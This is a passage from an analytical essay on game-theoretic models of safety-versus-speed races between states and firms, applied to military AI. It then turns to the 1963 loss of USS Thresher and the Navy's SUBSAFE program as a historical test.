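Enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology would greatly change the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that states would cut many corners on safety for a next-generation tank or fighter, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would leave them only slightly worse off than winning it. Much military AI is more like a tank than the first nuclear bomb. A program that sorts satellite images faster is useful, but a rival that gets one a year earlier does not gain a decisive advantage. In such cases, there is little pressure in the model to sacrifice safety, unless officials believe more is at stake.

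Officials' beliefs about whether a race is decisive matter in the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous, and that a state might cut safety merely because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. They also expect democracies to care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, but in their model a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, because one side's safety cuts cause the other's. This result assumes that both states are rational, and it remains to be shown that real governments respond to each other this way.

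### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by what the states knew and how far apart they were, and assign each a level of risk.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South African nuclear program: low | Race for intercontinental missiles: high |
| **Public information** | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He offered no proof, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the missile race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had shared its true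 capabilities. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the mistake can explain only part of the buildup.

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly demonstrated a capability that the United States was close to matching. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite program as urgent, gave it priority again. An American satellite test failed in December, and the first successful launch followed in January 1958.

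South Africa hid its nuclear program and assembled six weapons between 1979 and 1990. Its rivals did not know how far it had come, so they did not race to catch up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states know that they are far behind the nuclear powers. Argentina and Brazil could have built weapons but decided against a race they would have lost. North Korea did pursue weapons, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its greater enmity toward its rivals.

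These four cases fit the model partly because the meaning of "risk" changes between them. It means the number of missiles in one, the urgency of a satellite program in another, and the spread of nuclear weapons in the other two. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not identify a safety test in any of the four that a state dropped because of what it had learned about its rival.

Their account of the atomic bomb is closer to the argument about safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Decisiveness was low, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take. It then raised spending sharply and later carried out the first nuclear test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists had calculated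 that this was improbable, but some still worried on the day of the test. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

All this suggests that fear of a rival's progress made people accept more risk. However, a program that starts because of a rival can evidently continue after the rival stops being a threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear war planner, who observed that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

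### When news of a rival's restraint comes late

In the models above, North and South choose their safety once, so neither can respond to the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race over time between two firms whose technology advances at the same speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster may end all profits for both. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep the profits from what they have built.

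If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point the danger of going further outweighs the profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that reaches this point can stop, knowing that its rival will see it stop and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never go past this point in equilibrium.

If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, the firm that stops first is exposed in the meantime, because its rival gets further ahead, takes some of its profits and prolongs the danger. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, though they stop in others. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the racing equilibrium requires an average delay of at least 15 units of time, while a disaster takes only one unit on average to arrive, so slow news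 alone is not much of a threat in that example. When news is much faster, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first. They go somewhat too far while they wait, and the limit on this excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Distrust is a greater danger. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy" type that will never stop, and they measure trust by the probability that the rival is rational. Rational firms can end the race in two ways. One firm can stop first and gamble that the other will follow once it learns of this. Or both can stop on a date they both expect, but then each is tempted to carry on and check that the other has stopped.

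Faster news makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes checking cheaper, which can ruin a plan to stop together. Take the same example with trust at about 8 percent. If the average delay is longer than 2.3 units of time, the firms may stop together, though they may also race forever. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile and rational firms have a chance of ending the race again. (Trust of 8 percent can be enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of anything real.)

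Faster news reduces the trust a firm needs to stop first, so trust and transparency can therefore partly replace each other. Stopping first still requires some of both, because no amount of trust is enough when news is very slow, and even instant news cannot help firms whose trust is below about 5 percent. A plan to stop together requires more trust when news is faster. A government that improves its surveillance of a rival without improving relations could in principle end up in the middle range, where information arrives too quickly for the plan to stop together to work but too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile.

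In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never resume, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and start again. In this second model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady pace. If the danger rises slowly as this gap widens, both firms race. If it rises steeply, they hold back without any agreement, and in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

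This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's warning about information. In a race where states choose only once, learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk a state takes. When states choose repeatedly, a state that can see its rival's progress can also respond to it, and expecting that response gives the rival a reason to hold back. Military competition lasts for decades, so the case for openness is stronger than Armstrong's model suggests.

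### Which assumptions fit states

Fudenberg and Koh mention in both papers that their results may apply to competition between the United States and China. Some assumptions carry over easily because states, like firms, value being ahead, can't fully trust each other and learn of each other's decisions late. Whether other assumptions carry over depends on the technology.

The shared disaster is the most important of these. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that Armstrong's model gives every racer a payoff of zero after a disaster, implying that it hurts them all equally. That fits an escaped pathogen or an AI system beyond anyone's control, but not an automated missile battery that shoots down its own side's aircraft.

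Suppose instead that a failure hurts only the winner, so that the loser gets 1 − *e* whether or not the winner's technology works. With public information, South then overtakes if *s* − Δ > 1 − *e*, so North can choose a safety of 1 − *e* + Δ, up to a maximum of 1. In the example with *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, North's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the average risk for μ = 1 falls from 42 to 21 percent. South is more willing to let a careless North win because it no longer suffers from North's accidents. When *e* = 1, however, nothing changes, because the loser gets zero either way.

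Armstrong's model treats the worst possible defeat and a disaster as equally bad, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), allows a disaster to be far worse than any defeat. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If both fear disaster enough, both pause. If they fear it somewhat less, either they pause only if each trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the state behind it races. These possibilities matter if a system could kill everyone, but few of the systems that armed forces buy today could.

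Firms can also reduce enmity in ways that hostile states cannot. Bova and colleagues examine a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits. If all the firms value the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge to donate half cuts the effective enmity in half and doubles the leader's safety in a close race. States can share technology or build weapons jointly with allies, but North cannot easily donate half of its military advantage to a cause that South also values.

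Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each state's capability as fixed because, they argue, technology races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much. The Pentagon's request to triple its spending on drones and related defences in a year makes that assumption less plausible. The races in these models also all centre on a single technology, whereas military AI is a large collection of systems.

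In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and it ends when development stops. Weapons are dangerous mostly in use, and a drone that confuses its targets remains dangerous for as long as it is in service. Fudenberg and Koh also consider danger that persists after development stops. A firm then stops only when the risk is growing quickly, since it has to live with the existing risk either way. A high but constant risk would not stop the race, and adding the same amount of risk at every stage would prolong it, because firms would have less of a future to protect. If armed forces think the same way, a military that has already fielded many unreliable systems would be less worried about adding another.

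### Seeing capability and seeing care

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, "public information" means that each state knows the other's capability. Neither state sees the other's safety, so each has to infer from its rival's incentives how careful the rival will be. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm observes whether its rival has stopped, which is a form of restraint. "Transparency" can therefore refer to capability, safety or restraint, and evidence that one kind is dangerous is not evidence against another.

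Armstrong's model can show why the distinction matters. In the earlier race with *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, North's safety is 0.4 and the payoffs are 0.4 for North and 0.2 for South. If South, which is behind, could first commit itself visibly and irreversibly to total safety, North would win even with total safety of its own, so it would have no reason to take any risk. The chance of disaster would fall from 60 percent to zero, and both states would gain, with payoffs of 1 for North and 0.5 for South. The states know each other's capabilities in both cases, so only South's visible commitment to safety changes the outcome.

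Committing first would not help North in the same way. South could see North's choice and undercut it, so North would still choose 0.4. South's promise also has to be binding. If North chose total safety and South could then secretly cut its own safety to just under 0.8, South would win and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. North would foresee this and stay at 0.4. South therefore needs some way to prove, rather than just announce, that its precautions are still in place.

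Little formal work addresses this question, because many race models include no safety effort that a rival could observe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model applied to a race between the United States and China to artificial general intelligence, safety knowledge improves at the same fixed rate for both sides. The paper leaves for a companion paper a version in which each side chooses how much to invest in safety.

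In practice, a state can also show its capability more easily than the care it has taken over safety. It can fly a new drone past foreign cameras, as the Soviet Union showed its progress with Sputnik. A satellite can photograph the drone on a runway, but the picture won't show which tests it passed or skipped. To verify those, a rival would need access to records, software and perhaps the people who ran the trials.

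This access is risky for the state that grants it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see the conflict between transparency and security as a primary reason arms control treaties fail. If inspectors would learn too much, a state may prefer an arms race. The problem is worse when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when the technology is connected to other systems, because inspectors then learn about those systems too. AI has both problems. The software that recognises a truck for a delivery company may differ little from the software that recognises one for a missile, and the military version is connected to sensors and radios that its owner wants to keep secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025)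 adds that some verification methods could reveal unknown properties of a model and so improve a rival's capabilities.

A test report that lists the conditions in which a drone mistakes a bus for a tank is good evidence that the drone's owner tested it. An enemy who reads the report also learns how to deceive the drone. A state can avoid this by publishing its test procedures and keeping the results secret, roughly as Scharre proposes, but its rivals then have to trust that it follows the procedures.

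## When a state that is behind takes more risk

In Armstrong's model, a state that knows it is far behind cannot win, so it has no reason to take risks. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled a longer race, in which either side may catch up and the state that is behind can win with a lucky gamble. Their paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reaches the surprising conclusions that the state that is behind can be the more dangerous racer and that making a technology safer can make the race as a whole more dangerous.

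### A race in which states learn

North and South each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. After each period, each state has the same chance of moving up one level, until it reaches the top. In every period a state has up to three options:

- It can wait.
- It can use a weaker version of the technology that it understands well (partial use).
- It can use the strongest version it has (full use).

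Suppose North is at level 2. Its engineers have just finished a drone swarm that hunts for targets across a whole region, and they have spent years studying a simpler swarm that attacks only ships inside a marked zone. South, at level 1, has only the simpler swarm, which it has just built. South can therefore choose only between waiting and full use.

A state that uses the technology may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. A stronger version is less likely to fail. The risk of disaster depends on how well the state understands the version it uses, so full use is more dangerous than partial use. If both states act in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally strong. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without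 any risk of disaster, so a state may do better to wait.

In the model, the winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing. The model therefore fits a weapon that might start a nuclear war by accident, but not a state that would accept such a war to avoid defeat. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and his co-authors use the least dangerous one, so the risks they calculate are best cases.

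### The frustrated laggard

A simplified version of South's decision shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose South is certain that North will win next period unless South acts now. South's swarm would win with probability *w* and cause a disaster with probability *d*. Waiting is worth −*e*, and acting is worth −*d* − (1 − *w* − *d*)*e*. Acting is better if

*e*(*w* + *d*) > *d*.

With *w* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, South gambles if enmity is above 0.25. If the swarm is so poor that *w* is only 0.02, South gambles only if enmity is above 0.83. A state that is behind therefore gambles only if it strongly dislikes losing and its weapon has a reasonable chance of working.

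Now suppose South catches up. It has had time to study the simple swarm, so *d* falls to, say, 0.02, while *w* + *d* stays at 0.4. South also has an even chance of winning if both states wait, so waiting is worth −*e*/2 instead of −*e*. Acting is now better if *e*(*w* + *d*) > 2*d*, which is true when enmity is above 0.1.

| Enmity | South is behind | South has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | South waits | Both wait |
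| 0.1 to 0.25 | South waits | Both use the simple swarm, at a 2% risk each |
| Above 0.25 | South uses its swarm, at a 10% risk | Both use the simple swarm, at a 2% risk each |

The close race is riskier in the middle row, and the unequal race is riskier in the bottom row. The bottom row assumes that states which are level do not gamble on their strongest version, though they might if enmity is very high. The full model has the same pattern. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back until it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is closer to the leader cuts corners, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

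The leader may respond by taking more risk too, since winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. This motive disappears if an accident harms only the state that causes it, but both main results still hold in that case.

Armstrong's model suggests that close races are the dangerous ones. The results differ because catching up in that model only narrows the leader's margin, while here it also brings understanding, which makes the same weapon safer to use. A state that caught up by stealing a design without the test records would gain the capability but little of the understanding, so the reassuring half of the result would be much weaker.

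Third countries might conclude that they should help a frustrated laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and his co-authors are wary of both and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. A related GovAI model, *The IAEA Solution*, explores a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is of certain sizes.

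### How a safer weapon can raise the risk

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when each one becomes smaller, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. In the race model, the added risk can outweigh the original safety improvement.

In one example, enmity is low (*e* = 0.3), North starts at level 2 and South starts at level 1. Each state has a 25 percent chance of learning enough to move up in each period. The simple version fails harmlessly half the time, and the strongest level-2 version does so 5 percent of the time. Partial use has a 5 percent risk of disaster. Only the risk of disaster from full use varies, and the states' behaviour changes when it passes about 17 percent and again at about 20 percent. The last column of the table follows from these numbers.

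| Risk of each full use | North, ahead | South, behind | If South catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Full use | Full use | Full use | 17% |
| 18% | Partial use | Waits | Full use | 9% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Partial use | 4% |

The bottom row is the easiest to check. While both states wait, North has a 25 percent chance in each period of mastering the technology, which ends the danger. South has an 18.75 percent chance of catching up while North learns nothing. South therefore catches up first in 18.75/43.75, or three-sevenths, of races. Once the states are level, the first to act has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Half the time it fails harmlessly and the other state then takes the same 5 percent risk, which brings the risk for the period to 7.5 percent. Sometimes both fail and neither learns anything, so they try again, which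 raises the risk to 8.7 percent. Because the states draw level in only three-sevenths of races, the overall risk of disaster is three-sevenths of 8.7 percent, or 3.7 percent.

If engineers reduce the risk of full use from 22 to 16 percent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from 4 to 17 percent, because South now finds the gamble worthwhile and North acts at once rather than waiting to master the technology. Further improvements reduce the danger, but in this example they never bring it back down to 4 percent. Even if full use were barely riskier than partial use, at just over 5 percent, the race would still end in disaster slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

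Bitter rivals gain more from safety research. With *e* = 0.6, South starts to hold back only when the risk of full use reaches about 31 percent. Below that level, both states use their strongest versions anyway, so every safety improvement makes the race safer. Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model, but it makes a state more responsive to small improvements in safety. For example, an air force that refuses to fly a drone because it picks a wrong target once in 50 missions might accept one that does so once in 200, and then fly it every day.

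Risk compensation is a reason for caution about partial fixes, and perhaps about sharing them with a rival, but not about testing. The states in the model already know every risk exactly, whereas real states have to find out. Suppose the true risk of full use is 22 percent but both states believe it is 16. They would use their strongest versions immediately, and the race would end in disaster about 24 percent of the time. If a test revealed the true figure, both would wait, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 4 percent.

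### When the careless racer bears the risk

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked whether racers would still act safely if the unsafe racer bore the risk itself. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players follow simple strategies and tend to copy whoever does well, rather than calculating their best move. In their model, 100 players race in pairs. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. An unsafe player works 1.5 times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but has a probability *p* of losing everything it has gained.

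In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Let the prize be worth 1 per round of safe work. Two safe players share it and get 0.5 each. A safe player who meets an unsafe one gets nothing, while the unsafe player finishes sooner and gets 1.5(1 − *p*) on average. Two unsafe players get 0.75(1 − *p*) each.

With *p* = 0.6, a player facing a safe opponent gets 0.6 by being unsafe and 0.5 by being safe. Against an unsafe opponent, it gets 0.3 by being unsafe and nothing by being safe. So every player chooses to be unsafe and gets 0.3, although each would get 0.5 if all were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though each player has a 60 percent chance of ruining itself.

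The model has two thresholds for *p*. The players do better if everyone is safe than if everyone is careless when *p* is above 33 percent, where 0.5 > 0.75(1 − *p*). But safe play spreads through the population only when *p* is above 78 percent, where 0.5 > 2.25(1 − *p*), because it has to do better than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Between the thresholds, rules that enforce safety would help everyone. Below 33 percent, they would leave the players worse off because the gain from speed outweighs the risk.

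In a very long race, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize, so at *p* = 0.6 the safe players and those who copy their opponents take over. Military competition usually lasts for decades, which should favour caution, but a government that expects a decisive breakthrough or a war within a year faces the incentives of a short race. Han and colleagues also found that the results hold when the harm spreads to the other racers.

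These thresholds are very high for military accidents. An army that fields an unreliable drone may lose soldiers and equipment, but it rarely has a 78 percent chance of losing everything it gained from the program. If the first state to field a weapon got all the benefit, the risk of accidents to its own side would seldom be enough to stop it from neglecting safety.

### What volunteers did in a similar race

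Han later helped to test this kind of race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338, whose average age was about 28. The volunteers played in pairs, each as a company, and saw each other's choices after every round.

A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

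Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing their race earnings. Players received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more, including a small sum from an earlier task that measured their willingness to take risks.

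Players chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, contrary to the researchers' main preregistered prediction that they would be safer at 90. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation). A player's taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices.

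The opponent's behaviour did predict unsafe choices. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high. This would raise a player's chance of choosing unsafely from 50 percent to about 70 percent. The pattern resembles the third claim in the race-to-the-bottom argument, that each side's cuts to safety cause the other's. But the researchers did not control the opponents' choices, and they warn against reading the link as cause and effect. An experiment with scripted opponents would test the causal claim more cleanly.

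The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 57 percent. This estimate was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that left out the player's first move. When the player's own last choice had been unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to take slightly more risk. The results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe choices also put players ahead, so players who take risks tend to be in the lead.

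Players who expected to lose also had little reason to avoid risk, because under the rules a setback could strike only those who won or tied. In the Stafford model, by contrast, a gamble by a state that is behind can cause a disaster whether or not that state would have won, so the experiment does not test that model directly.

An experiment with volunteers playing for a few pounds can show that a race's structure is enough to produce unsafe choices in people with no grudge against each other and no particular taste for risk, but not how often states would make such choices. Players had two minutes to decide alone, with nobody's life at stake. A defence ministry takes years, hears objections from its own testers and may have to explain soldiers' deaths to the public. Players could also see every unsafe choice their rival made, whereas states hide theirs. If players copy unsafe choices because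 they see them, secrecy might make states less likely to do the same, although a suspicious government may assume its rival is taking risks anyway.

### When self-interest favours restraint

Two recent papers on superintelligence argue that a state may choose restraint out of self-interest alone. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, as most calls to race do, that the first superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, a rival might go to war to stop the project, and losing control of the system would be catastrophic. The paper treats rule by an adversary and human extinction as equally bad for a state.

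In its example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds the system. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either Chinese dominance or loss of control. Building is the smaller danger, so the United States races. But if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10 percent, restraint would be safer. The race is therefore a stag hunt. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1. (The paper's table appears to have the two mixed outcomes the wrong way round. With 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for its rival, as the text implies, restraint is better if the chance that the other side will show restraint is above one in nine.)

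In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a safe victory is worth 1, the worst possible defeat 0, and a disaster −*C*. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. In one of their cases, the winner gets everything and capability largely decides the outcome. If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and both states pause to work on safety, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 percent. Pausing is therefore worth 0.12 to the laggard and racing is worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so it prefers to pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. The leader has less to gain from racing and more to lose. By the same calculation, it will pause even against a racing laggard once *C* is above about 1.4.

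If *C* is between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This is the same frustrated laggard pattern, although the model has different rules. If the two states were equally capable, a joint pause would be stable once *C* reached about 1.6, provided each trusted the other. Each would pause regardless of what its rival did only if *C* were above 8.9.

Restraint in this model therefore depends on how much worse a disaster is than defeat for the state that causes it. At *C* = 0, where the two are equally bad, as in Armstrong's model, the state that is behind always races in this example. *The Manhattan Trap* also treats defeat and disaster as equally bad, but it is more hopeful because states can agree not to build the system, so that neither is defeated. Such an agreement depends on trust, whereas in Roussel's model a large enough *C* makes restraint the best choice even against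 a rival that races.

For most military AI, losing a war would be worse than an accident. Suppose that defeat would be ten times as bad for South as a serious accident with its new drone swarm. If the swarm had only a 2 percent chance of saving South from defeat and a 10 percent chance of causing the accident, South would still expect to gain from using it, because 0.02 × 10 is more than 0.1 × 1. *Safety Not Guaranteed* does not cover a state in that position, and fear of an accident alone would not restrain it. The self-interested case for restraint is strongest for the few systems whose failure could be worse than losing, such as warning software that might mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack.

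## Submarine safety in the Cold War

American and Soviet submarines offer a test of the race-to-the-bottom argument. Both navies built nuclear-powered boats from the 1950s, armed them with nuclear weapons and hunted each other. In 1963 the US Navy lost a new submarine after a shipyard had cut short a safety inspection. The Navy then made its safety rules much stricter, although the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return.

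### The loss of USS Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet attack submarines. On April 10, 1963, she sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard, including 17 civilians. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the navy's account of what probably happened:

1. A pipe joint in the engine room failed and let in seawater.
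2. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding.
3. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion.
4. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.
5. The boat grew heavier and sank until her hull collapsed.

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints (sealed with a silver alloy) that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. The traditional test was to fill the pipes with pressurized water, but some joints that passed had later failed at sea. In early 1962 the navy gained an ultrasonic test that could find bad joints.

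The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) describes how Portsmouth Naval Shipyard used ultrasonic testing during Thresher's nine-month refit. In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships, the navy's headquarters for ship design and construction, warned the yard that failures of brazed joints had made inspection urgent, and told it to keep at least one ultrasonic team at work throughout the refit and test as many joints as possible. The yard ordered the inspection on a "not-to-delay vessel" basis, so the tests could not hold up the boat's return to sea. By the end of November the team had tested 145 old joints and rejected 13.8 percent. On December 4 the yard decided not to strip the insulation from any more pipes, and the tests stopped, although Thresher stayed at Portsmouth until April.

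If the other joints were as bad as the sample, more than 400 of the 3,000 were below standard. That figure is rough because the team had started with the joints that were easiest to reach. Nobody told the Bureau of Ships about the results or the decision to stop.

Portsmouth had already had worse results on another submarine, Skipjack, where 22.5 percent of 322 joints failed ultrasonic tests. The president of the court asked Captain John Guerry, a witness from the yard, whether this had worried the yard's managers as Thresher's refit approached. "I don't believe it did," Guerry replied. He also thought his team had let record-keeping slow its work on Thresher, where it had to identify each joint on paper. On Skipjack, the team had not recorded which joints it tested.

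Thresher could dive to 1,300 feet, nearly twice as deep as earlier American submarines. A U.S. Naval Institute analysis of the court's records concludes that the navy had not adapted its designs, inspections and procedures to the extra depth. Before the accident, crews had tested the system that blew air into the ballast tanks for only a few seconds at a time, in shallow water. The court ordered a longer test on Thresher's sister boat Tinosa while it was tied to a pier, and ice formed in the pipes. The navy could therefore have found one of the faults that probably killed the crew without a deep dive or a long delay.

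Analysts still dispute whether a joint failed. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, a navy listening array 30 nautical miles away detected the reactor's pumps and the attempts to blow the ballast tanks, but no flooding. USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* argues from acoustic recordings that an electrical failure came first. The court had warned that people might come to accept conjecture as fact. If the critics are right, the missing joint tests did not cause Thresher's loss, but the yard had still sent her to sea without them.

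### Why the yard stopped testing

This is good evidence that the navy sent an inadequately tested submarine to sea, but weaker evidence that rivalry with the Soviet Union was the reason. The court's findings about the inspection mention delay but not the Soviet Union. Officers also had a technical argument for stopping the inspection. They believed an old joint must be sound if it had survived more than 40 dives to full depth and a series of shock tests.

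Rivalry may have affected safety indirectly, by giving the navy more work than its engineers could supervise. In four years the navy's annual shipbuilding program had grown from about $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion. Over the same period the limit on civilian staff at the Bureau of Ships fell from 3,800 to 3,100, and the number of naval engineering officers fell from 1,057 to about 840. During Thresher's refit, Portsmouth was also building five submarines, converting one and overhauling five more. The yard had, however, increased its quality-assurance staff from 152 to 243 in two years.

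In race models, a state is a single player that chooses how safe to be. In 1962, however, headquarters asked for more testing, and a shipyard did less without reporting it. The risk rose without the American government deciding to accept it. An agreement with Moscow would not have helped, because the American government could not have kept a promise about inspections if it did not know that its own yard had stopped them.

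### How SUBSAFE works

The navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the accident. The program has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of the boat and to get the boat back to the surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and reactors. Suppose that a yard has to replace a valve on a pipe that carries seawater during a major overhaul:

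1. Engineers have already mapped every part that the boat needs to stay watertight or to recover from flooding. The valve is on the map, so the strict rules apply to it. The oven in the galley is not.
2. Before anyone opens the pipe, the yard draws up papers that define the job and the standard it must meet. The people who authorize, perform and certify the work all sign their names.
3. The yard proves that it has the right valve, made of the right material. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the program, its records can go back to the mine and the smelter.
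4. Workers document each weld, inspection and pressure test. SUBSAFE calls these records "objective quality evidence", and without them the navy cannot certify the valve, however well the welder did the job.
5. Independent reviewers check the records, and auditors examine a sample of the records and of the installed equipment.
6. A senior official certifies the boat for sea trials. After the trials, a second review decides whether she may dive without restrictions.
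7. For the rest of the boat's life, crews and shipyards inspect critical parts at fixed intervals, and any repair inside the boundary starts the paperwork again.

Three offices have to agree before the official can certify a boat. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and following the rules. A separate technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions, and the safety office conducts audits. Each can stop the process until the others resolve its objection, so a manager who is running late cannot relax the standards to save time. Auditors also visit contractors, shipyards and the navy's headquarters to check whether their working practices can produce boats that meet the standards.

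In 1963 the court had found that no organization at any level of the navy had sole responsibility for submarine safety, and that Portsmouth sometimes treated specifications as goals rather than requirements. Thresher could sail with more than 2,800 old joints that nobody had checked by ultrasound, because the yard had made the tests optional. The most important change under SUBSAFE is that a missing record is itself a reason to withhold certification.

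After the Thresher accident, the navy faced a real tradeoff between safety and performance, and it chose safety. It restricted all its submarines to 500 feet, and the court of inquiry recommended keeping a depth limit on each boat until the navy had reassessed it. Boats of Thresher's class lost more than half of their diving depth, only six months after the Cuban missile crisis.

The rules needed continual enforcement. Sullivan told Congress that reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency after years of success, and that people had again begun to see standards as goals. The navy made the safety office an independent organization only in 1985, so the office's independence cannot explain the program's record in its first 22 years. In 2003, Sullivan also worried that mandatory staff cuts would leave too few engineers to oversee construction and maintenance. This threat came from the budget,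 more than a decade after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

### American losses before and after

Sullivan testified that the navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963, one every three years, and only one since. The average hides an earlier improvement:

| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1945 | 13 | 2.4 years |
| 1946–1963 | 3 | 6 years |
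| 1964–2003 | 1 | 40 years |

A fair comparison uses the middle row, 1946–1963. At that rate, the navy would have lost six or seven more submarines by 2003. If losses had continued at random at the same rate, the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 percent. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the fleet and its technology also changed over those 40 years.

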